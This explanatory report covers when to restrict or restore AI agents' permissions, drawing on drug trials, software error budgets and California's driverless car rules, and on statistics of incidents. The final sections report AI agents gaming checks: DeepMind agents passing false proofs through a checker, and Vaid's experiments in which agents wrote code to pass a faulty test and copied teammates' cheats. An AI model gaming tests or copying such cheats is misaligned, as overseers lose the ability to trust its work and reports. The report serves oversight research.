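Withdrawing an AI agent's permissions is usually less disruptive than reimposing a lockdown. A lockdown closes schools and businesses for weeks, whereas withdrawing an agent's permission to issue refunds may only mean that employees issue them for a few days. If an agent's mistakes are small and easy to reverse, it is reasonable to repair the agent while it keeps working. After a serious incident that nobody can explain, pausing the agent is the better choice, because the incident may be the first sign that harm is much more frequent than anyone thought.

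Restrictions do have a cost that is easy to overlook. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on coding agents, treats autonomy as a privilege that uses up three budgets: money, risk and human attention. It suggests choosing the plan for a task that gives the highest value of

E(V) − λC − μE(L) − νH

Here E(V) is the expected value of the work, C is the computing cost, E(L) is the expected loss from failures and H is the human attention the plan needs. The Greek letters are weights that the organisation chooses. Requiring approval for every action raises H and lowers E(L), though perhaps not by much, given that the testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code. The paper warns against giving agents too little work as well as too much.

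All of this assumes that whoever makes the decision counts everyone's losses. If a stranger bears the $50,000 loss, the company still gains $2 on every task and has no financial reason to withdraw any permissions.

### Dose escalation in drug trials

A patient who reacts badly to a new drug doesn't make the next patient ill. Doctors testing cancer drugs therefore have a staged rule for harm that is largely independent. Its best-known version, the "3+3" design, starts with three patients on a low dose. The doctors watch them for a set period, often three or four weeks, for side effects serious enough to limit the dose. What happens next depends on how many patients have them:

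- If none of the three do, three new patients receive the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of the additional three has a serious side effect.
- If two or more patients at a dose do, the doctors stop raising it and go back to the dose below.

Each dose corresponds to a stage, the observation period to a dwell time, and the second serious side effect to the trigger. The rule is crude. The trial goes on to the next dose about 91% of the time if the current dose would seriously harm 10% of patients, and still does so about 17% of the time if it would seriously harm half of them.

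A 2006 drug trial in London showed why waiting matters. Researchers gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart, too soon to see how one man reacted before dosing the next. All six became critically ill, although they survived. One man's reaction did not cause another's, but the staff could have avoided five of the six injuries by waiting long enough after the first dose. European regulators later advised waiting between one person and the next when a new drug is first given to people.

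A fairly direct inference from medicine is that a company should give a new agent permission to a few users, then wait long enough for mistakes to surface before extending it to more. If people usually take a month to find a coding agent's flaws, a week without complaints is little evidence that the code it wrote that week is sound. Doctors also keep monitoring and treating patients after they stop giving a drug, and a company should likewise keep checking and fixing an agent's past work after withdrawing its access.

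The 3+3 design's thresholds don't transfer to AI agents. The design can accept a dose that seriously harms one patient in six because the patients usually have advanced cancer and have agreed to the risk. Someone whose database an agent deletes may not have agreed to any risk, or even known about the agent. Patients' bodies also vary, while six copies of an agent share one model and may all miss the same problem.

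### Error budgets in software

Google's engineers use a rule that fits everyday mistakes better. As Google's *Embracing Risk* explains, the company doesn't try to make its services perfectly reliable, because that would be expensive and slow, and most users wouldn't notice the difference. Instead, a product team sets a reliability target, and the shortfall it permits is called the error budget. The team can keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains.

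Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes a policy for a mobile game. If the target is that 99.9% of requests succeed, and the game receives a million requests in four weeks, the error budget is 1,000 errors. If errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review, with at least one top-priority task to address the root cause.

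This rule has only two stages, normal releases and a freeze. Spending the whole budget triggers the freeze. The freeze works largely because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so stopping them removes the main source of new failures while old errors drop out of the four-week window.

If an agent's mistakes come from the model itself, freezing updates would preserve the flaw, and the company would need to restrict the agent's permissions or autonomy instead. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes doing this with an error budget, which is used up by made-up actions, policy breaches, work outside the agent's scope and excessive spending. The agent gets more autonomy while the budget is healthy and more human review as the budget runs down. Once the budget is spent, the agent's autonomy can't expand.

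Suppose a company allows one minor error per 1,000 tasks. An agent doing 10,000 tasks a day has a budget of 280 errors over four weeks. It normally makes 5 errors a day, which uses half of the budget. Then a bad update raises this to 80 a day. Each new day adds 80 errors to the four-week total and removes 5 old ones, so the total goes from 140 to 215 and then to 290. The agent exceeds its budget on the second day. If the company also required approvals once the agent had used three quarters of its budget, the approvals would start on the first day.

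The budget grows with use, so an increase in customers won't trigger a restriction by itself. But the amount of harm the company permits grows too, so the company needs a separate limit on the total if the harm is serious.

Errors also differ in kind. In Google's example of an app for storing contacts, engineers should quickly fix a bug that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, but it may be right to take the whole service down if the app shows one person's private contacts to someone else. A company that counted both kinds of error against one budget could tolerate an agent leaking a customer's records because the agent had made few small mistakes that month.

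Google says the system depends on its reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch. Google also lets a team loosen its target if it is struggling to release features. That's a reasonable trade for a photo service, where users mostly want new features. If an AI company loosened its limit on unauthorised actions just after exceeding it, the limit would not restrict much.

Freezes also have side effects. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases when it ends. A company that suspends an agent for a month could create the same problem if it restores the agent's access and releases a month of untested changes at the same time. Restoring access first and then introducing the changes gradually would be safer.

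An investigation can also come before a freeze. Google Cloud describes a service that fails half of its requests for an hour for no obvious reason. Engineers prioritize the investigation for the next week. If they still can't find the cause, they pause new features until the outage is more than 30 days old. The pause then ends even if no one has explained the outage. That is hard to justify for an agent that might do the same thing again the next day.

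### California's permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest of these cases to AI agents, because in both, software acts in the world and its developer gains permissions in stages. An outside regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), decides when a driverless car company may advance and can order it back to an earlier stage.

California finalised its current rules in April 2026. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, a company must test its vehicles with a driver inside, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Before a driverless service begins, the company must complete at least 100,000 miles of testing in total for a light vehicle, or a million for a heavy one. It must also submit a safety case, a document that explains why the vehicle is safe and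 gives the evidence. The company must satisfy the DMV that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the rules don't define.

The mileage minimum is a dwell time measured in miles driven, and it has the same weakness as a minimum number of actions for an agent. A fleet of 1,000 cars could cover 100,000 miles in a day if each drove 100. That total would not show whether the cars have problems that emerge slowly or appear only in winter.

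Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a permit covers only the conditions that the DMV has approved. A company has to apply again before its self-driving cars can use a new type of road, enter a new area or drive more than 15 miles per hour faster than the permit allows. For most light vehicles, reapplying means another 25,000 miles of testing. A company that runs AI agents could likewise require a separate application, with its own evidence, for each new permission. The DMV's list of changes that need approval includes a new make or model of car, but not a new version of the driving software. A rule for AI agents would probably need to cover new versions of the underlying AI model, since they can change how an agent behaves even when its permissions stay the same.

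The best-known withdrawal happened under earlier rules. In August 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Running fewer cars reduced the public's exposure to collisions but did not make each mile driven any safer.

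On October 2, 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She was seriously injured. On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, immediately and with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The department judged the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the company had not disclosed full details of the collision.

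The suspension came 22 days after the collision, almost the same delay as in the worked example. The danger did not grow during that time, but every mile the cars drove carried the risk of another injury. The DMV moved Cruise back two stages but still let it test with a safety driver, which gave Cruise a way to show that it had fixed the cars. An AI company could do the same by letting a suspended agent propose actions for a person to carry out.

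The DMV acted on what Cruise had told it as well as on what the car had done. Incomplete reporting is also a useful trigger for withdrawing AI agents' permissions. A regulator that relies on a company's reports can't judge whether the next stage is safe if the reports leave out the worst part, and a company that runs agents has the same problem with a contractor who hides incidents. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service in California, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

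Under the older rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit. The 2026 rules add narrower options. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, exclude its cars from certain roads or weather, or require a person in each car. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. An immediate suspension based on an open federal recall of the driving system applies only to the recalled vehicles. To have a restriction lifted, the company must satisfy the DMV with data describing how it has addressed the problem.

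Local emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. An equivalent rule for AI agents would let an organisation under attack order a lab to keep its agents away without first persuading the lab that anything was wrong.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began offering freeway rides in November 2025, at first to a select group of riders, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). From early April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in California and Arizona more than a dozen times. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and then recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). By late July,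 its cars were returning to freeways, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's explanation that cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market but continued its service on ordinary streets.

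The DMV acted on near misses within a week, and its restriction was narrow. Waymo said that the Burlingame incident involved no collisions or injuries. Acting on near misses is a much better standard than waiting for a car to hit a construction worker.

Keeping the cars off freeways for two months necessarily stopped the incursions, but the corrections didn't prevent them from starting again after the cars returned in July. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". If that means one didn't cause another, it is probably true, but independent incidents keep happening until someone fixes their cause. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of November 18, it had given no date for lifting it.

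## Judging an agent's safety from few and poorly counted incidents

A company that has repaired an agent needs proof that it is safe before lifting a restriction, as the California DMV does with Waymo. The company has to decide how many tasks the agent must complete without an incident to regain its permissions. Serious incidents are rare, so the decision may depend on whether there were none, one or two, and one missing report can change the outcome.

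### What incident databases count

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to correct public incident reports for delay, exposure and media attention. It uses Google search data to discount surges in reporting that come from media attention, though the researchers thought driverless cars didn't need this correction.

The study then places each kind of harm in one of six phases. The first four are no known occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, and a steady high level that nobody has brought under control. In the last two, safeguards reduce that level and eventually make incidents rare. A harm can move back a phase if a safeguard stops working.

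For driverless cars, the researchers used 75 incidents from a public database built on media reports, covering July 2014 to February 2025. Incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days, and 57% of months had none. A trigger based on these data would have had nothing to count in most months, and the incidents it did count would often have happened months earlier.

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions within ten days, so the researchers compared the database with those reports. The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months didn't produce a statistically significant correlation either. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

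Some of this mismatch is expected because newspapers seldom cover a scraped bumper. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. But a company or regulator that relied on the news could still barely have told which phase the mandatory reports implied.

The researchers concluded that experts, not an automatic count, should decide the phase, with the data as one input. Someone who reads the reports can see that a cluster of incidents follows a company's launch in a new city. To demonstrate this, the researchers picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's first there in 2022, and the 2023 collision that ended Cruise's service in the state. These events marked changes in how many driverless cars were on the road. To draw conclusions about risk, the researchers had to assume that companies rarely make their cars more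 dangerous, which is exactly what a safety trigger is supposed to check. They also picked these events already knowing what had happened afterward.

The study is good evidence against automatic triggers based on media reports, but much weaker evidence that expert panels do better. It doesn't rule out an automatic trigger that uses a company's own complete records.

Public records of agents' failures have similar gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. An agent built on generative AI took some action in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The registry includes researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws, which mostly show what could happen, so the 24% is not the share of agents' failures that cause harm. Kumar and colleagues say that the percentage reflects what they collected.

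*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) warns that its catalogue probably overrepresents incidents that people like to write about. Incident reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions or what the agent had read just before it went wrong. The project failed to reproduce 12 incidents, mostly because the reports left out what led the agent to the harmful step. A company that reads about another firm's deleted database may therefore not be able to tell whether its own agent has the same flaw.

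An organisation's own logs should give a better count of incidents, if it has them. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action an agent takes. In the other organisations, a month may have no known incidents only because nobody could check everything the agents did.

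### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent tasks, each with the same probability p of causing an incident. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If an agent causes an incident in a fraction p of its tasks, its chance of completing n independent tasks without one falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the agent would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. *Missing data as data* credits this shortcut, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

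A company needs about 300,000 tasks without an incident to support a claim that an agent causes fewer than one incident per 100,000 tasks. That would take a month for the agent in the earlier examples, which does 10,000 tasks a day, and more than four years for an agent that does 200 a day. Even with no incidents, AWS's window of 50 actions rules out only incident rates above about 6%.

The bound is the highest incident rate the agent could plausibly have, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that in drug safety, the rule can make a side effect nobody saw in trials look more common than it is. A company whose agent has completed 3,000 tasks without an incident can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, but it has no evidence that the rate is that high.

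The rule also assumes that the company would notice any incident. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a company detects a share s of incidents, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). A company that detects half of them needs 600,000 tasks with no detected incident to support the same claim.

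### Tightening after one incident or two

A trigger can fail by missing a dangerous agent or by restricting a safe one. The table shows the percentage chance that each of two agents would meet the trigger within 300,000 tasks. The first agent causes one incident per 100,000 tasks, and the second causes one per million.

| Tighten after | Agent with 1 incident per 100,000 tasks | Agent with 1 incident per 1,000,000 tasks |
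|---|---|---|
| One incident | 95% | 26% |
| Two incidents | 80% | 4% |
| Three incidents | 58% | 0.4% |

Whether to restrict an agent after one incident or two depends partly on how common dangerous agents are. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, 10 of them dangerous. If it restricts agents after one incident, it restricts about 33, of which 9 or 10 are dangerous. If it waits for two, it restricts about 11, of which 8 are dangerous. Waiting avoids about 20 mistaken restrictions, but it leaves one or two more dangerous agents unrestricted and lets the other 8 cause a second incident before they are restricted.

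With more data, the company could better separate the two kinds of agent. If it watched each agent over a million tasks and tightened permissions after four incidents, it would catch 99% of dangerous agents and restrict only 2% of the safer ones. But four incidents would have to happen first, which is acceptable only if each does little harm.

A company can avoid some of this trade-off by responding in two steps. After the first incident, it could require a person's approval for that type of action while it investigates. After the second, it could withdraw the permission. A false alarm then uses some staff time, and the agent has less opportunity to cause a second incident. The investigation may also show whether the permission is safe sooner than counting more incidents would, because finding a flaw that affects every refund is much stronger evidence than one incident.

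### Checking every day

The table applies only if the company fixes the number of tasks in advance. In practice, managers look at the figures every day, and each additional look increases the chance of a false alarm.

Many companies use one AI model to score another's work. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tracked the gap between such a judge's scores and people's scores. A standard statistical test on that gap, run once, gives a false alarm 5% of the time. When Li reran the test after every new score, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams of scores where nothing had changed.

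A sequential test allows repeated checks without this problem. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, trace the method to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. It keeps a running score of how much better one explanation fits the data than another. For the two agents in the table, after n tasks and k incidents, the score is approximately

L = 10^k × e^(−0.000009n)

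The score starts at 1. Each incident multiplies it by 10, because incidents are ten times as frequent with the dangerous agent. Each clean task lowers it slightly, and 100,000 of them reduce it by about 60%. The company tightens the agent's permissions if the score reaches 20. If the agent is the safer kind, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) names Ville's inequality as the theorem behind this guarantee.

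Under this rule, one incident is never enough to withdraw a permission. Two are enough if both happen within about the first 179,000 tasks, and three if they happen within about 435,000. The company could also restore a permission when the score falls to 1/20, which takes about 333,000 tasks with no incidents. Each incident adds about 256,000 tasks to that wait. The gap between 20 and 1/20 serves the same purpose as separate thresholds for closing and reopening.

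Wald's test requires specifying in advance how much more dangerous the bad agent would be, and a wrong guess can delay or prevent the alarm. Vaccine researchers developed a version that estimates the increase in risk from the data. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied it month by month to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*. They compared cases after vaccination with rates from 2018 and 2019, and required at least two cases before declaring a signal. Because some insurance claims had not yet arrived, they also lowered the expected number of cases.

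The test gave its first signal for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, at the end of April 2021, and for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, at the end of September. Both signals came before Korean regulators took safety measures. The test gave no signal for an unrelated bowel condition that Jeong and colleagues had included as a check. But they ran the test after the fact and chose the conditions partly because of what regulators had already concluded, so the study doesn't show how well the method would have found an unexpected side effect. They also had two years of national data from before the vaccines, whereas a company seldom knows how often its employees used to make the mistakes its agent now makes.

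Even a sound test can mislead if data collection changes. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the American system in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to carry less risk of seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. This was most likely because the data systems had become better at recording seizures. A company that improves its logs when it introduces a new agent could easily make the new agent look worse than the old one.

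Late reports cause a different problem. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that sequential tests usually assume the data behind earlier checks will not change. If the company learns in June of an incident from March, it has to recalculate the score, and the simple guarantee may no longer hold.

The severity of the response to an alarm also matters. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a study of automated forecasting, one kind of sequential alarm went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The damage came from how the system responded to its alarms. Temporarily requiring approvals is a safer automatic response than a complete shutdown, unless the possible harm is severe.

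### When the tasks are too similar

All these calculations assume that tasks are independent, but agents' tasks often aren't. Suppose the 300,000 clean tasks came in 3,000 batches of 100 nearly identical requests, and an agent that gets one request wrong gets the whole batch wrong. The company then has only 3,000 independent results, so the upper bound on the incident rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. For the same reason, two incidents from one batch should count as one towards a two-incident trigger.

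Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that a driverless car's moments on the road are at best approximately independent, because each resembles the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a longer clean record can eventually lower the confidence the assessor can justify under worst-case assumptions. A very long run of successes may mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy case. This doesn't happen if the software might be completely free of faults, but few people would claim that a language model might be.

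Salako and Muhammad were mainly concerned with logs that record failures but not their types. A safety monitor in a car can brake for no reason or fail to brake for a real hazard. If a log doesn't distinguish between these failures, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can dangerously overestimate the software's reliability. An agent's log should likewise distinguish between refusing a valid refund and paying a fraudulent one.

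### When the agent or its work changes

A new model, tool or type of customer can make the old record a poor guide. But discarding it completely would be wasteful if there is good reason to think the change made things no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an earlier record still counts as evidence in one such case. A driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer driving situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from winter raises that minimum to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more from summer would.

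In this example, an old result is worth about an eighth of a new one. That fraction depends on the assumptions, and additional winter driving adds less and less as the record grows, so dividing by eight isn't a general rule for discounting an agent's old record. The calculation also assumes that the car's software doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A new language model can behave quite differently from the one it replaces, so the old model's record is probably weaker evidence about the new model than a car's winter record is about its summer driving.

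An old record can delay an alarm. If a company let the sequential score keep falling through a million clean tasks, a new flaw would have to cause six incidents in quick succession to raise the score to 20. The company should therefore restart the test whenever it changes the model or adds a permission. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, which is a reason to avoid needless changes.

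If the supplier replaces the model every few months, a small company whose agent does 200 tasks a day will never record 300,000 tasks on one version. A supplier could pool the records of many customers, but only for tasks and permissions that are reasonably alike.

### When the people or software keeping score change

*The Digital Apprentice* distinguishes three reasons an agent's scores might fall: the agent got worse, the professional it learns from now works differently, or the scoring criteria changed. Only the first is a reason to demote the agent. To detect changes in an AI judge, Li has people grade a fixed set of examples before monitoring begins, and the judge then regrades some of them at regular intervals. Because the examples stay the same, a shift in the judge's grades means the judge has changed. In tests with one real update to a judge, this method identified the judge as the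 cause in all 60 runs.

Human reviewers change too, usually by paying less attention, as Claude Code's testers seemed to do during long sessions. The fewer mistakes an agent makes, the less often careful review catches one, so reviewers of a good agent may gradually relax the scrutiny that produced its good record.

A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known ones. Suppose reviewers correct 2% of an agent's outputs, below the 5% limit for promotion. The company then slips in 100 outputs with known errors, and the reviewers catch 25. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent's true error rate is about 2% ÷ 0.25 = 8%, and it should not be promoted. The true rate may be even higher, since invented mistakes tend to be easier to spot than real ones. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

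### Building confidence from past safe operation

A company can't collect enough evidence about very rare harms before it deploys a system. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before an assessor could be 95% confident that they cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than that target would still need 69 million miles without a death.

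They therefore ask a more modest question: given the record so far, how much longer can the system operate before the chance of a mishap becomes unacceptable? They call the answer the confidence horizon. It depends on the length of the clean record and on P, the probability, judged beforehand, that the system has no dangerous faults at all. For a future period k times as long as the past one, their worst-case confidence in having no mishap works out as the lowest value of

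[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × x]

where x, between 0 and 1, is the chance that a faulty system would have had no mishap so far. A fault that causes trouble constantly would already have shown itself, and an extremely rare one will probably stay hidden. The worst case is in between, a fault with a fair chance of having escaped notice until now and of appearing soon.

An assessor who starts out 82% confident that a system will never have a mishap can, after a clean record, be 95% confident of no mishap over as many further tasks as the system has already done. Starting at 92% extends this to five times the past record, and starting at 50% reduces it to a fifth. A clean record alone can't support forecasts much longer than these, because being 95% confident over a hundred times the past record would require starting out almost 95% confident.

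The horizon is shorter if the number of vehicles grows. With P at 92%, two months of clean driving by a fixed fleet supports ten more months. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, a year of clean driving supports only about another year and a half. By the same reasoning, the horizon for the agent whose use doubles every 30 days stops growing at about 78 days, however long the clean record becomes.

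A good reason to expand in small stages is that they give a company more time to notice a problem before its evidence runs out. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs 5 vehicles for two years and then starts adding 10 a month, which cuts the horizon to about 10 months. If it instead adds 3 a month for the first year and 10 a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

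The method has a serious weakness for language models, because P can't be high for a system already known to make mistakes. Bishop and colleagues make much the same point about driverless cars that rely on machine learning, but suggest that a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, could plausibly have no faults. The equivalent for an agent would be a small piece of software that blocks payments above $100, and a company could reasonably be far more confident in that than in the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments show that such confidence can be misplaced when the barrier is complicated or set up wrongly.

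A single mishap also removes all the confidence the method provides, since it proves the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is right early on, when one serious accident would be alarming, but not after long use, when even an acceptably safe system will eventually have one. The method doesn't cover a system that keeps changing, unless its developers can show that the changes don't make it less safe.

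### Counting near misses

Near misses are usually far more common than incidents, so they can provide evidence much sooner. Suppose an agent has 100 near misses for every incident. The dangerous agent in the table would average 10 near misses in 10,000 tasks, and the safer one would average 1. If the company investigates any agent that reaches four near misses, it will investigate the dangerous agent 99% of the time and the safer one 2% of the time. A threshold of four incidents in a million tasks gives the same percentages, but counting near misses takes one day instead of 100, and the company may find the problem before anyone has been harmed.

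The calculation works only if the ratio of near misses to incidents stays the same. A stricter filter raises the number of blocked actions while reducing harm. If an agent learns to avoid the actions the filter recognises, blocked actions go down, but harm may not. Near misses are also weak evidence about dangers with different causes, so an agent that often tries to delete the wrong file may never leak a password. A company should therefore check periodically whether near misses and incidents rise and fall together.

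What stopped the error also matters. Apolitical's *Learning before harm* argues that a near miss doesn't prove a process safe, because sometimes a safeguard stops the error and sometimes a person just happens to notice it. It gives the example of two nonexistent legal authorities in submissions for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service, which said generative AI may have been the source. When a sandbox blocks a deletion, the safeguard has worked, but when an employee happens to spot the deletion a minute before it runs, the company has been lucky and should treat the event almost as seriously as an incident.

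Near misses are most useful when they lead to repairs. Bishop and colleagues cite work showing that if each accident or near miss gives developers some chance of removing the fault behind it, the total number of accidents over a system's life is limited. They caution that repairs to machine learning systems may not be as reliable, and the failure rate may just go up and down.

People also have to report the near misses that software doesn't record. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making reports easy and protecting the people who raise concerns. A rule that automatically demotes an agent after a few near misses gives teams that depend on the agent a reason not to report them. It would be safer to base automatic demotions on software logs and use employees' reports to start investigations.

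## When agents' failures do spread

Agents increasingly read one another's code, messages and files, so one agent's mistake can lead to another's. For example, OpenAI's agents influenced one another in the Hugging Face incident. A company with rising incidents needs to know whether failures are spreading between its agents, because restricting one agent won't stop a failure that others have already picked up.

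### Three explanations for a rising count

Incidents can rise because agents affect one another (transmission), because many copies of one model share a flaw, or because people are using the agents more. On a chart of daily incidents, all three can look the same.

Growth in use is easy to recognise if every task stays equally risky, since the incident rate doesn't change, but harder when new customers bring riskier work. Suppose an agent causes one incident per 100,000 tasks at large firms. The company then starts selling it to small shops with messier records, where it causes five per 100,000. Once the shops account for half the tasks, the overall rate has tripled to three per 100,000, although the agent is the same and nothing has spread. The company would see this only by calculating the rate for each group of customers separately.

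A shared flaw can look even more like an outbreak. Suppose copies of one model at 200 firms all misread a new invoice layout, and a supplier introduces the layout one region at a time. Neighbouring firms would start paying wrong amounts within days of each other, and on a map the failures would seem to spread from firm to firm. To check, the company could give the invoice to a copy of the agent that has had no contact with the others. If that copy makes the same mistake, the mistake can happen without contact between agents.

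The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an unusually clear case of a failure spreading between agents. One agent found a way to get false mathematical proofs past an automatic checker. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones.

The evidence is often less clear, because agents already inclined to misbehave may seek out bad examples. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about a message board that OpenAI's agents used. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board's readers might have cheated more than other agents even if it had not influenced them. The foundation considers it still unclear how strongly the behavior spread.

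| Evidence | Transmission | Shared flaw | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | Rises | Rises when the trigger appears | Stays flat within each kind of work |
| Agents with no contact with affected ones | Seldom fail | Fail if they meet the same trigger | Fail at the usual rate |
| Isolated copy given the same task | Usually succeeds | Usually fails | Fails at the usual rate |
| Cutting contact between agents | Reduces new failures | Has little effect | Has little effect |

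Cutting contact between agents is the most informative test, especially if the company chooses at random which agents to disconnect. More than one explanation can also be true at once, because copies of one model are likely to follow the same bad example, and growth in use may give each agent more contacts.

### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

The most detailed evidence that failures spread between agents comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and recorded each one's design and planned analysis beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

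Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer to pass the test.

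Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. A manager who saw a third of a team start cheating might well mistake the effect of this shared instruction for contagion.

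Cheating also spread between agents. When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted the records and changed one feature at a time, which rules out that cheaters had sought out other cheaters. Adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

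Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. A company that blocks a bad piece of work should therefore probably also hide it from other agents, though Vaid did not test whether that stops the spread.

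Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. The record didn't label any code as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

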